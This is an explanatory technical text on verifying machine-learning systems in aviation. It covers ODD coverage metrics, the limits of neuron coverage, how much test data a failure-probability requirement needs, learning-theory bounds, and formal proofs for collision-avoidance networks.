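Visibility and distance are continuous, so the levels in the ODD table are already a simplification. EASA suggests splitting the ODD into hypercubes (boxes with one dimension per parameter) by dividing each parameter into intervals as fine as the application requires, then counting the data points in each box. The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With ten intervals per parameter, six parameters give a million boxes. The 16 attributes that Werner and colleagues listed for a collision-avoidance network would give 10¹⁶ boxes, but only 12,000 pairs of values from different attributes.

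Some boxes describe situations that cannot occur or cannot cause harm. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for removing them. Engineers first merge closely related parameters. They then work out how the remaining parameters depend on each other and turn those dependencies into constraints. They divide what is left into bins and check which combinations of bins contain at least one data point.

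The German Aerospace Center team tried the method on VerticalCAS, a research system with five inputs that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft.

| Input | Range | Bins |
|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude of the other aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 |
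| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 |
| Previous advice | Nine possible values | 9 |

Multiplying the number of bins for each input gives 55,296,000 combinations. With only five inputs, the team did not need to merge any. But it reduced two of them to a single bin each, because the previous advice does not describe the positions of the aircraft and the other aircraft flew level in all the simulations. This left 192,000 combinations.

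The next reduction came from physics. The team counted a vertical gap of 100 feet or less as a near collision. Since the other aircraft flies level, the gap can close by at most 3,200 feet per minute. With a time t left, a near collision is possible only if the relative altitude is at most

h(t) = min(1,500 feet, 100 feet + 3,200 feet per minute × t)

With ten seconds left, for example, the limit is 633 feet. Stefani and colleagues removed the combinations above the limit and those in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically, which left 76,416.

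They then checked 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations. The data filled 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations (3.36%) and 2,001 of the 76,416 (2.62%). These low figures are unsurprising because the simulations weren't designed for coverage, but they show that a large volume of data adds little coverage when most of it describes similar encounters. The analysis also lists every empty combination, so engineers can simulate the missing encounters.

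Stefani and colleagues say that their constraints discard no safety-relevant combination. This is doubtful for encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart, because a faulty network could advise the pilot to turn a descent into a climb towards the other aircraft. Merging the nine previous advisories is also risky, because the network receives the previous advisory as an input and could respond well after one and badly after another. The team acknowledges that a filled bin shows only that someone tested those conditions, not that the system behaved correctly.

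Other measures avoid bins altogether. Stefani and colleagues summarise a comparison of three by Hirschle and colleagues:

- The convex hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that encloses all the data. It has a clear boundary but ignores gaps inside, so a few approaches at the extremes of the ODD would appear to cover everything between them.
- Another measure draws a sphere around each data point and treats the space inside as covered. The result depends heavily on the radius and can exceed 100%.
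- Kernel density estimation places a smooth bump on each point and adds the bumps up, much as Christensen and colleagues did to derive an ODD from data. It copes better with many parameters and shows where data are thin.

Density estimation is the most useful of the three for the landing display, although someone still has to decide what density is too low. A region may contain few approaches because testers neglected it or because aircraft rarely fly there.

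### Checking the proportions

The same group examined representativeness separately in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026). They compared simulation data with a target distribution for each parameter. They recommend taking the target from real-world data where possible, and otherwise from reference simulations, physical reasoning or expert judgement, in that order. They relied on expert judgement in their demonstration, which used VerticalCAS and its horizontal counterpart, again with 1.97 million rows of data.

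EASA mentions the chi-squared test as one way to compare distributions. It calculates how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if the data really came from the target distribution. With this many rows, the test detects differences too small to matter. It rejected even the time to closest approach, which matched its target almost perfectly. The team therefore measured the size of the difference in two other ways. If P(x) is the target share of data in bin x, Q(x) the observed share, χ² the chi-squared statistic and n the number of rows, then

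Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x))

Cramér's V = √(χ² / n)

KL divergence and V are both zero for a perfect match. KL divergence rises sharply when a bin that should contain data is empty. The team treated a divergence of 0.5 or a V of 0.4 as a failure. It based these thresholds on general statistical conventions, not safety requirements.

| Parameter | Bins filled | KL divergence | Cramér's V |
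|---|---|---|---|
| **Vertical system** | | | |
| Relative altitude | 89.65% | 1.0382 (fail) | 0.1682 (good) |
| Own vertical speed | 64.35% | 1.5507 (fail) | 0.2357 (moderate) |
| Time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.0013 (excellent) |
| **Horizontal system** | | | |
| Distance to the other aircraft | 100% | 0.0236 (excellent) | 0.0212 (excellent) |
| Bearing of the other aircraft | 99.41% | 1.1164 (fail) | 0.2782 (moderate) |
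| Relative heading | 95.29% | 1.1599 (fail) | 0.5563 (fail) |
| Other aircraft's speed | 100% | 0.0444 (excellent) | 0.0202 (excellent) |
| Time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0019 (excellent) | 0.0060 (excellent) |

The relative-altitude data fill almost 90% of their bins but still fail on KL divergence. The target was a broad bell curve across 2,800 feet in either direction, but most of the data lay within 500 feet. Stefani and colleagues concede that the target may be the problem, since realistic encounters mostly involve small differences in altitude. A developer could make the same data pass by choosing a narrower curve. Developers should therefore justify the target, ideally from flight records, and choose the measure before they look at the test data.

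Checking one parameter at a time can also miss unrealistic combinations. Suppose a tenth of the landing display's test approaches are at dusk and a fifth are in rain, as in operation, but all the rain falls by day. Both parameters would pass. To avoid this, engineers using Wiesbrock's method specify how often each condition occurs and write rules for the dependencies, such as rain reducing visibility. Algorithms then calculate a probability for every combination, and testers draw test cases according to those probabilities. Wiesbrock demonstrates the modelling on automatic trains. The method saves engineers from filling in large tables of conditional probabilities, but they still have to know how strongly rain affects visibility.

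EASA commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, partly to find better ways of assessing data. The MLEAP consortium's *MLEAP Final Report* (2024) identifies more than fifteen factors that influence how complete and representative a dataset is. None of the methods tested could isolate even some of these factors, and all gave "fuzzy" information that experts had to interpret. Almost no tools existed for the purpose, so the consortium built indicators from more general measures, such as entropy and the similarity between samples. These indicators gave usable results for tables and images but not for speech.

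The consortium says an objective measure is difficult because it would require knowing the exact extent and distribution of everything the system will encounter. It also found a trade-off between representativeness and coverage of rare cases, because a model learns a rare case properly only if developers give it extra examples. Developers cannot avoid this trade-off in training data, but they can avoid most of it in test data by using two separate sets.

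### Neuron coverage

All these measures describe the inputs, whereas structural coverage in DO-178C shows which parts of the program the tests exercise. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) proposed neuron coverage as an equivalent for neural networks. A neuron is one of the small computing units that make up a network's layers, and it counts as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons covered.

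The measure was attractive because it could distinguish thorough tests from superficial ones. Pei and colleagues found that, in most of the systems they tested, one random input executed 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. They give the example of a network that distinguishes faces from cars, with one neuron that responds to noses and another to red. Ordinary photographs rarely activate both strongly, so testers might never discover that the network mistakes a clown for a car.

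DeepXplore alters images step by step to activate more neurons and to make several networks trained for the same task disagree. It found thousands of errors in 15 models. In one case, a self-driving network steered into a guardrail after the tool slightly darkened the image. These errors do not show that increasing neuron coverage, the share of neurons activated by the tests, finds faults, because the tool was also searching directly for disagreements.

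Later evidence on coverage measures is mostly unfavourable. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs achieved close to 100% neuron coverage, and reports that testing beyond that point found failures. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, examined five networks and four data sets, grouping similar errors and counting each group as one fault. On natural images, they found no correlation between the leading coverage measures and the number of faults. The diversity of the images' visual features was a better indicator of how many faults a test set would reveal.

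*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) replicated an earlier study and confirmed that coverage-driven searches find defects less effectively than searches that follow the network's gradients (how its output responds to small input changes). But retraining on the results of the gradient searches did not repair the defects that the coverage-driven searches had found, so coverage-driven searches may still reveal different defects.

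Newer measures are based on how widely neurons' outputs vary, rather than whether they cross a threshold. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) introduces one, NLC, and reports that it correlates strongly with a test set's ability to reveal faults. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues dispute this in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026). They mostly criticize the measure itself, which for a single neuron is the variance of its outputs. Two tests that produce outputs of +10 and −10 score 100, but adding two more that produce +5 and −5 lowers the score to 62.5, although the larger set tests everything the smaller one did. NLC's developers proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score. The score then depends on the order of the tests, and it varied by up to 10.42% in experiments by Kim and colleagues. It also has no maximum, so testers cannot tell when to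 stop.

Kim and colleagues also question the evidence about faults, which came from images altered to fool the network (adversarial examples). Such images can produce unusual neuron outputs, but this does not show that the measure would respond to an ordinary wet-runway picture that the detector gets wrong. Testers might reasonably use neuron outputs to decide which unlabelled images to label first. An assessor has no good reason to accept a neuron coverage percentage as evidence that testing is complete, and EASA's list of completeness checks does not include one.

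### Conditions that no parameter describes

Two approaches can fall into the same cell and look very different, because the landing display's ODD has no parameter for the surroundings. One runway may lie in green farmland and another in a desert beside a parallel motorway. EASA accepts that nobody can codify every possible background in an image. Yet the background can matter a great deal, as it did for the bear classifier that relied on snow.

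A simple precaution is to count runways as well as approaches, because the 54 approaches that cover every combination could all be to the same runway, and the test would then include only one background. The rule that no test runway may appear in the training data also helps, because the test surroundings are then new to the detector.

Software can also look for differences that nobody has named. In a technique called Input Domain Coverage, a separate network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and testers check which combinations of those numbers their images cover, much as they would with light and visibility. Kim and colleagues describe this coverage as strongly correlated with fault detection. However, the numbers have no obvious meaning, so engineers cannot write requirements about them or ask a pilot to find an airport that would produce a particular value.

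EASA suggests another option, a discriminator that estimates the probability that a data set comes from the intended operating conditions. Developers can build and check it with ordinary flight video because it needs no labelled corners.

People can find parameters missing from the ODD by starting with the data. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures from research on automated driving. One is how much of the ODD the recorded scenarios cover, and the other is how much of the recorded driving fits the defined scenario categories. For the landing display, reviewers could watch 1,000 randomly chosen approaches and note anything the six parameters do not describe. If 40 of them showed long shadows across the runway, the developers could add the sun's angle to the ODD. If only one showed a frozen lake beside the runway, they could add similar images to the tests without creating a parameter.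 Reviewers will miss conditions too rare to appear in their sample, so pilots still depend on the monitor for those.

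## How much test data a probability requirement needs

To show with 95% confidence that the runway detector meets RWY-1, its limit of 1 failure in 1,000 approaches, testers need 2,995 independent approaches with no failures. This number depends only on the limit, which the safety assessment sets, and on how much risk of a wrong verdict the assessors accept, so it is the same for a model of any size.

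### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a detector fails on each approach with probability p. It passes one approach with probability 1 − p, and n independent approaches in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers want a detector that breaks the requirement to have little chance of passing by luck. If α is the largest chance they accept, then

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

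n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001 and α = 0.05, the right-hand side is 2,994.2, so the testers need 2,995 approaches. The 95% confidence, 1 − α, describes the test rather than the detector, and means that a detector that fails on 1 in 1,000 approaches or more will pass at most 5% of the time. When p is small, n is close to 3/p for 95% confidence and 4.6/p for 99%.

The amount of test data needed grows quickly as the probability limit tightens. For scale, the last column of the table uses the flight rate of the cargo airline owned by Xwing, a US developer of autonomous aircraft. The airline made about 400 flights a week, according to *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023).

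| Limit on failures | Approaches needed, no failures | Approaches needed, one failure allowed | Time to fly the no-failure test at 400 approaches a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 (RWY-3) | 59 | 93 | 1 day |
| 1 in 1,000 (RWY-1) | 2,995 | 4,742 | 7 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 | 17 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 474,385 | 14 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 47 million | 1,400 years |
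| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 140,000 years |

A zero-failure test often rejects good detectors. One that fails on 1 in 2,000 approaches, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing 2,995 approaches without a failure. Allowing a failure helps, at the price of a longer test. The probability of at most one failure has to stay within α:

(1 − p)ⁿ + n · p · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ α

For RWY-1, this gives 4,742 approaches. A detector that fails on 1 in 10,000 approaches would pass the longer test 92% of the time, compared with 74% for the shorter one. To have a good chance of passing, developers need either a detector that fails several times less often than the requirement allows or a great deal of test data.

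A measured failure rate below the limit is not enough to show that a detector meets the requirement. Four failures in 5,000 approaches is a rate of 0.8 in 1,000, but a detector with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would fail four or fewer times in 44% of such tests. With four failures, testers would need about 9,150 approaches to be 95% confident that the true rate is no more than 1 in 1,000.

Testers also have to choose the number of permitted failures before they start. Suppose they plan to run 2,995 approaches with no failures permitted, see one failure, and decide to continue to 4,742 with one permitted. A detector whose failure probability is exactly at the limit then has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

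*Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) proposes a method for deciding whether to approve a controller as test results come in. After each simulated landing, the method updates the probability that the controller meets its reliability requirement. The controller is approved if that probability exceeds an upper threshold and rejected if it drops below a lower one. Otherwise, testing continues. Jiang and Yang point out that 10 successes in 10 landings and 200 in 200 give the same success rate but very different amounts of evidence. By the zero-failure rule, 10 successes rule out only failure rates above 26%, while 200 rule out those above 1.5%.

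The Bayesian method needs a starting belief about the failure rate. If that belief treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, a 95% probability of meeting RWY-1 requires 2,994 failure-free approaches, one fewer than before. A more optimistic starting belief would reduce the number, so an assessor should ask what justifies it. Checking after every landing gives a poor detector more chances to pass, so the thresholds have to be strict enough to compensate. Jiang and Yang tried the method in a simplified two-dimensional simulator, where they could draw the starting conditions and disturbances for each landing independently. They say correlated landings would need a different calculation.

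### Video frames and effective sample size

At ten images a second, four approaches produce 3,480 images, which is more than 2,995. But successive images of a runway look much alike, as they did for the taxiway signs, so their results are not independent. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent images the set is worth. If N images come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two images in the same group, the effective sample size is

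N / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

A ρ of 0.5 means roughly that, if the detector fails on one image, it also fails on half of the others from that approach. With 870 images per approach, the 3,480 images are equivalent to 3,480 / 435.5, or about 8 independent images. If all the images from an approach gave the same result, they would be equivalent to 4, one per approach.

The formula describes how much an average varies, so it is only a rough guide for a test with no failures, but it is still useful for detecting exaggerated claims. Durand and colleagues had 3,488 real images in their test set, all from nine flights. If ρ were 0.5, these would be equivalent to about 18 independent images. If each flight counted as one test, nine successes would rule out only failure rates above 28%. Durand and colleagues estimated their failure probability in simulation, not from this set.

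Whole approaches can be correlated too. Suppose the testers record 2,995 approaches to 50 runways, and a detector that fails on one approach to a runway fails on about 5% of the others to that runway. The effective sample size is then about 760. More flights to the same runways could never raise it above 50 / 0.05, or 1,000. With ten approaches to each runway, the testers would need about 4,340 approaches to 435 runways to reach an effective sample size of 2,995.

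The same correlation affects how developers divide the data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* assigns whole runways to data sets at random, so that all images of a runway stay together. Durand and colleagues kept images from one landing together but deliberately trained on every runway the aircraft was expected to use, including those at 65 airports served by Xwing's airline. They call this "healthy" overfitting. It is reasonable for an operator with a fixed list of destinations, because testers can visit every runway instead of relying on a sample. But the test result would not apply to an airport the operator added later.

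### Reweighting tests of rare conditions

Testers who oversample rare conditions have to weight the results before they estimate the failure rate in service. Each test's weight is its condition's share of operation divided by that condition's share of the test set. In the earlier example, half of the runway detector's test approaches are at dusk, compared with a tenth in service, so each dusk approach gets a weight of 0.2.

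| Condition | Test approaches | Failures | Share of test set | Share in service | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 4,000 | 2 | 50% | 90% | 1.8 |
| Dusk | 4,000 | 20 | 50% | 10% | 0.2 |

Without weights, 22 failures in 8,000 approaches is a rate of 2.75 in 1,000. With weights, the rate is

(2 × 1.8 + 20 × 0.2) / 8,000 = 0.95 in 1,000

which is below the limit in RWY-1. However, the two daytime failures account for nearly half of the estimate, and another test of the same size could easily produce none or five. The 95% upper limit is roughly 1.5 in 1,000, so these 8,000 approaches do not show that the detector meets RWY-1. A random sample of 8,000 would have given almost the same precision. Oversampling makes the estimate for dusk more precise, not the overall one.

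The weights are only as reliable as the figures for how often each condition occurs in service. Weighting also cannot correct for a condition that the testers never tried, because there are no results to weight.

Even an accurate overall failure rate doesn't show whether failures are concentrated in one condition, such as low sun over a wet runway. Suppose the detector fails on 1 in 20 approaches in rain at dusk, which make up 1 in 200 approaches, and never fails otherwise. Its overall failure rate is 0.25 in 1,000, a quarter of the limit, and the detector has a 47% chance of completing 2,995 random approaches without a failure. The MLEAP consortium raises the same concern about a model with 95% accuracy, whose value depends on how the 5% of cases it gets wrong are distributed.

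The developers could therefore add a second, looser limit that applies to every condition separately. Showing that the detector meets a limit of 1 failure in 100 approaches takes 299 approaches without a failure. The nine approaches listed earlier cover every pair of values in the ODD, so flying each of them 299 times, to as many different runways as possible, would test every pair against this limit. That is 2,691 approaches, slightly fewer than the random sample for RWY-1. The detector that struggles with rain at dusk would almost certainly fail this test.

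### Bounds from learning theory

Learning theory offers a way to limit a model's error without a large test set. A generalisation bound limits the gap between a model's average error on its training data and its average error on new data from the same source. EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* requires applicants to provide such a bound, in the form

Pr(gap < ε) > 1 − δ

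where ε is the largest gap they tolerate and δ is the chance that an unlucky choice of training data makes the gap larger.

The classic bound depends on the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It measures a model family's flexibility as the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. For a VC dimension of d and n training examples, EASA gives the bound as

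gap < √((d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

For a network with a VC dimension of 10,000, which is tiny by current standards, a million independent training examples give a bound of 0.23 when δ is 0.05. Even if the network made no errors in training, the theory would guarantee only that it errs on fewer than 23% of new inputs. Reducing the bound to 0.001 would take about 170 billion examples.

The bound is so loose because it has to hold for any source of data and for every model that the training could have produced, including ones that merely memorise the examples. A large network can memorise a great deal, even if in practice it learns something more useful. EASA concludes that for large models such as neural networks the bounds are often too large to be useful without an unreasonable amount of training data, though it says sharper bounds may be found in future. The MLEAP consortium's experiments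 support this conclusion, with bounds that were precise for moderately sized networks in aviation tasks but inconclusive for deep ones. The consortium also warns that some measures used to predict how well a model generalises are negatively correlated with how well it actually generalises.

EASA therefore points applicants to bounds computed on test data, which do not depend on the model's complexity. Developers finish the model before testing it, so the bound has to hold only for that model, not for every model the training could have produced. EASA notes that the drawback is needing a large test set in addition to the training data. Applicants also have to protect the test set. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) warn in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* that evaluating several models on the same test set can invalidate the guarantee unless developers carefully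 control this reuse.

The amount of test data needed also depends on the formula. Hoeffding's inequality, a common test-set bound, limits the gap between measured and true error to √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) for n samples at confidence 1 − δ. Reducing this gap to 0.001 at 95% confidence takes about 1.5 million approaches, 500 times as many as the zero-failure rule requires. Hoeffding's inequality requires more because it must hold even for a detector that fails half the time, where results vary most, while the zero-failure rule uses the fact that no failures occurred. For a low failure limit, developers should calculate the bound directly from the number of failures.

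Both kinds of bound apply to an average over all inputs, so neither would reveal the weakness in rain at dusk. EASA tells applicants to take this averaging into account. Both bounds also assume that the aircraft will meet the same mix of conditions as in the data. Cima and colleagues call checking this assumption an essential prerequisite for any guarantee on unseen data.

### A statistical verifier for vision-based landing

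In 2023, engineers at Xwing and researchers at Stanford University tried to estimate a runway detector's failure probability with far fewer tests. In their certification argument, Durand and colleagues assigned the detector to level C and allowed it to miss the runway on at most 1 in 10,000 approaches. They then treated the detector as a black box, looking only at its inputs and outputs, and used an algorithm called Bayesian safety validation to estimate how often it failed.

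Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, describe the algorithm. Engineers first choose the conditions to vary, here the distance to the runway and the angle of descent, and specify how likely each value is in operation. A flight simulator renders an image for one combination, and the engineers record whether the detector finds the runway. From these results, the algorithm fits a surrogate, an inexpensive statistical model that predicts whether the detector would fail in conditions nobody has tried. It then selects three new combinations to test:

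- one where the surrogate is most uncertain
- one on the predicted boundary between success and failure
- one inside the predicted failure region, chosen in proportion to how often it occurs in operation

After enough rounds, the algorithm evaluates the surrogate on a grid of 250,000 combinations and adds up the operational probabilities of the combinations where the surrogate predicts a failure. This uses the same reweighting as the previous section, but with predicted failures instead of observed ones.

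Moss and colleagues tested the method on artificial problems with known failure probabilities. It was more accurate than two sampling methods that each used 252,500 samples per run. On the problem most like runway detection, plain random sampling produced no estimate.

For the runway detector, Durand and colleagues stopped after 33 rounds, or 99 simulated images, to show what applicants could do after a poor result. The estimated failure probability was 5.8 in 1,000, 58 times the limit. They suggested switching the detector on only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, where they expected it to meet the limit. Developers could instead improve the model, but the certification team would describe the failures only in general terms so that nobody could train on the test cases. Durand and colleagues also proposed flying some of the selected conditions with a real aircraft to check the simulator.

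The zero-failure rule requires 29,956 approaches for the same limit. The surrogate can use fewer only because it assumes that similar conditions are likely to have similar results. This is plausible for distance and descent angle, but failures caused by glare or an unusual background may not depend on either. Adding parameters would cover more causes but require more tests, and Moss and colleagues note that the grid may not scale to many dimensions.

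The estimate also averages over positions along the approach, whereas the limit applies to whole approaches. A detector that always missed the runway between 3 and 4 nautical miles out could have a low average failure probability over positions and still fail on every approach that starts 4 nautical miles out. The method works well for finding where a detector fails, but its failure probability is best read as a rough estimate that depends on the simulator.

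Both papers reported that the work was supporting an application to the FAA for an autonomous cargo aircraft. Later research has mostly improved the search for failures. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) cites two 2025 successors by Kochenderfer and others. One adapts its test conditions to the system's state during a run, and the other produces examples of failures with a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators. Jiang and Yang return to the older question of how many successes justify approval.

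### Failure rates that testing cannot reach

Durand and colleagues' illustrative hazard analysis allows a catastrophic error in the aircraft's pitch angle on at most 1 in a billion approaches. To demonstrate this, Xwing's airline would have to fly for 140,000 years without a failure or a software change. Simulators are faster, but they would have to reproduce conditions so rare that nobody has observed them, and engineers could not check that they did.

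Extrapolating from a shorter test does not help much. If every failure rate is equally likely before testing, a million approaches without a failure give only an even chance that the next million will also be free of failures. Engineers therefore cannot show by testing alone that a system meets the failure rates required where a failure would be catastrophic. This problem is older than machine learning. Engineers address it in ordinary software by relying on rigorous development, but that is a weaker answer for a learned model.

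Redundant detectors could reduce the amount of test data needed if their failures are independent. If three detectors each fail on 1 in 1,000 approaches and their failures are independent, all three fail together on 1 in a billion, and the same 2,995 recorded approaches could be enough to test each of them. But if 1% of their failures have a shared cause, such as glare that blinds all three cameras, they fail together on 1 in 100,000 approaches, which is ten thousand times as often. Detectors trained on the same images and labels are especially likely to share errors. Showing by testing alone that shared failures are rare enough would still take 3 billion approaches.

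A monitor similarly reduces testing only if engineers can justify its miss rate in some other way, such as an analysis of common causes. Testing the whole landing display against its limit of 1 in 100,000 would take 299,572 approaches. Because the monitor is supposed to catch 99% of the detector's errors, the detector can be tested against a limit of 1 in 1,000, which takes only 2,995 approaches. But to confirm the monitor's 1% miss rate by testing, it would have to catch 299 detector errors in a row, which would take about 299,000 approaches if the detector errs once in 1,000.

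Durand and colleagues' design monitors the detector in several layers. A health monitor checks the detector's confidence, whether the corners form a plausible runway, whether it is the expected runway, and whether the estimated position has jumped. Other systems compare the result with radio guidance and satellite navigation. The confidence and shape checks catch an error only if it lowers the detector's confidence or produces an implausible shape. A detector that steadily marks a parallel taxiway would pass both, and only a comparison with an independent position or runway record would reveal the error.

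The third reply is to use learned models only where the permitted failure rate is high enough to test. EASA's present limit of level C has this effect, though EASA says it will revisit it as experience grows. This assumes that the safety assessors have judged the consequences of a failure correctly. If pilots came to trust the landing display after years of good service and checked their usual instruments less often, misleading guidance could have worse consequences than the assessors assumed.

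Service experience can also add evidence. EASA asks applicants to set target values and thresholds in advance, record operational data, and update the original safety analysis with the results. A fleet making a million approaches a year would complete the 299,572 approaches needed for the landing display's limit in less than four months. But nobody labels runway corners in flight, and an error that the monitor misses leaves no alert in the records. To count such errors, the operator would have to save the images and check a random sample of approaches against surveyed runway positions.

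## Proving requirements and testing the deployed model

Each test covers a single input, so even a million passed tests do not guarantee that a model will handle the next one correctly. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a region, including inputs that nobody has recorded. The requirement has to take the form

for every input x in region X, the output f(x) lies in Y

where f is the frozen network. Engineers must be able to define both X and Y mathematically. A program called a verifier then looks for a counterexample, an input in X whose output lies outside Y. If the verifier shows that no counterexample exists, it has proved the requirement. If it finds one, the engineers have a failing test case they can rerun. If it runs out of time, the requirement remains undecided.

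### A proof for two neurons

A tiny network shows how this works. ReLU(z), the most common neuron function, equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise.

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y = h1 + h2

Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the requirement is that y is at most 1.5.

The simplest method is to compute the range of each value in the network from the ranges of its inputs. Since x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2. This bound is too loose to prove the requirement because it allows h1 and h2 to both equal 1, although x1 and x2 cannot each be larger than the other.

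Splitting the problem into two cases solves this. If x1 is at least as large as x2, then h2 is 0 and h1 is at most 1. If x2 is larger, h1 is 0 and h2 is at most 1. Either way y is at most 1, so the requirement holds. If the requirement had been that y is at most 0.9, the verifier could have returned the counterexample x1 = 1, x2 = 0.

Branching verifiers apply the same idea to larger networks. Where the bounds are too loose, they choose a neuron and consider the cases where its input is positive and negative separately. They stop splitting a case once the bounds prove the requirement for it. A network with n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network. But most cases never arise in practice, and they found that splitting about a tenth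 of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest.

Tighter bounds also reduce the number of splits. A verifier can bound each neuron by a linear formula instead of a fixed range. If z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2, which gives

y ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 − x1 + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel out, and the linear bounds prove the requirement without splitting. Such bounds are rarely this exact in larger networks, so the leading verifiers combine them with splitting.

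### The collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had replaced a 2-gigabyte table of advice with 45 small networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs: the distance, direction and relative heading of the other aircraft, and the speeds of both. Each network scores five options, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

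Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but this could not rule out faults in encounters that were not simulated. Katz and colleagues instead tried to prove ten properties, including these seven.

| Situation | Required behaviour | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set value | Proved for 41 networks, timed out for 4 |
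| Similar to the above | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, violated by 35 |
| Other aircraft directly ahead (two properties) | Never "clear of conflict" | Both proved for 42 networks |
| Other aircraft near and approaching from the left | Strong right turn | Proved for 1 network |
| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | Timed out for 1 network |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Violated by 1 network |

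Thirty-five networks violated the rule about the worst score, but the fault was in the requirement. The networks were designed to favour their previous advice, so a poor score for "clear of conflict" could be acceptable even when the other aircraft was far away. The "weak left" counterexample revealed a real fault in the network, which disagreed with the original table. Katz and colleagues expected retraining to correct it. Engineers therefore have to investigate a counterexample as they would a failed test before deciding whether to change the model or the requirement.

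The proofs for the first property took an average of 2.7 hours per network. Verifiers have since become much faster. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 186 combinations of network and property from ACAS Xu, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, solved all of them, proving the property for 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. PyRAT took less than three seconds for each of the first 45.

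Verifiers can have bugs too. In the competition's main track, the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one. Engineers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they cannot check an answer of "proved" this way. An applicant could confirm important proofs with a second, independently written verifier. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to produce proofs that other software can check.

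### Why an image containing a runway is harder

The ACAS Xu inputs are physical quantities, so engineers can define a region such as "near and approaching from the left" as a range for each input. A pilot can then check that the region matches the intended situation. The same is true of a Collins Aerospace network that estimates an aircraft component's remaining life from sensor readings. One of its properties is that the estimate stays within an expected range when the readings are within given ranges. In the 2026 competition, seven tools settled all 62 instances for this application, proving the property in 45 and finding a violation in 17.

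RWY-1, the runway detector's limit on misplaced corners, applies to every image of a runway within the ODD. Engineers cannot define that set of images mathematically, because nobody can specify in terms of pixel values what a runway looks like.

Giving each pixel a range of brightness does not solve the problem. A region wide enough to contain both daytime and dusk images of the same runway would also contain images in which nobody could recognise a runway, because each pixel could vary independently.

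Most proofs about images therefore start from one image and allow only small changes to it. These proofs can handle large networks. In the competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 instances for an image classifier with 138 million parameters. It also proved 66 of 72 instances for a simplified object detector with images of 52 by 52 pixels, where each instance required at least one box to keep identifying the same object. However, one benchmark covers camera movements of only around 10 micrometres, whereas an aircraft on approach at 120 knots moves about 6 metres between the landing display's images.

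EASA likewise considers formal methods promising for demonstrating robustness, but currently limited to local evaluations. It also suggests using them to find images that cause the model to make errors and adding those images to the training data. Local proofs could show that sensor noise does not disrupt the runway detector's output on selected images, but the 2,995 test approaches for RWY-1 would still be necessary.

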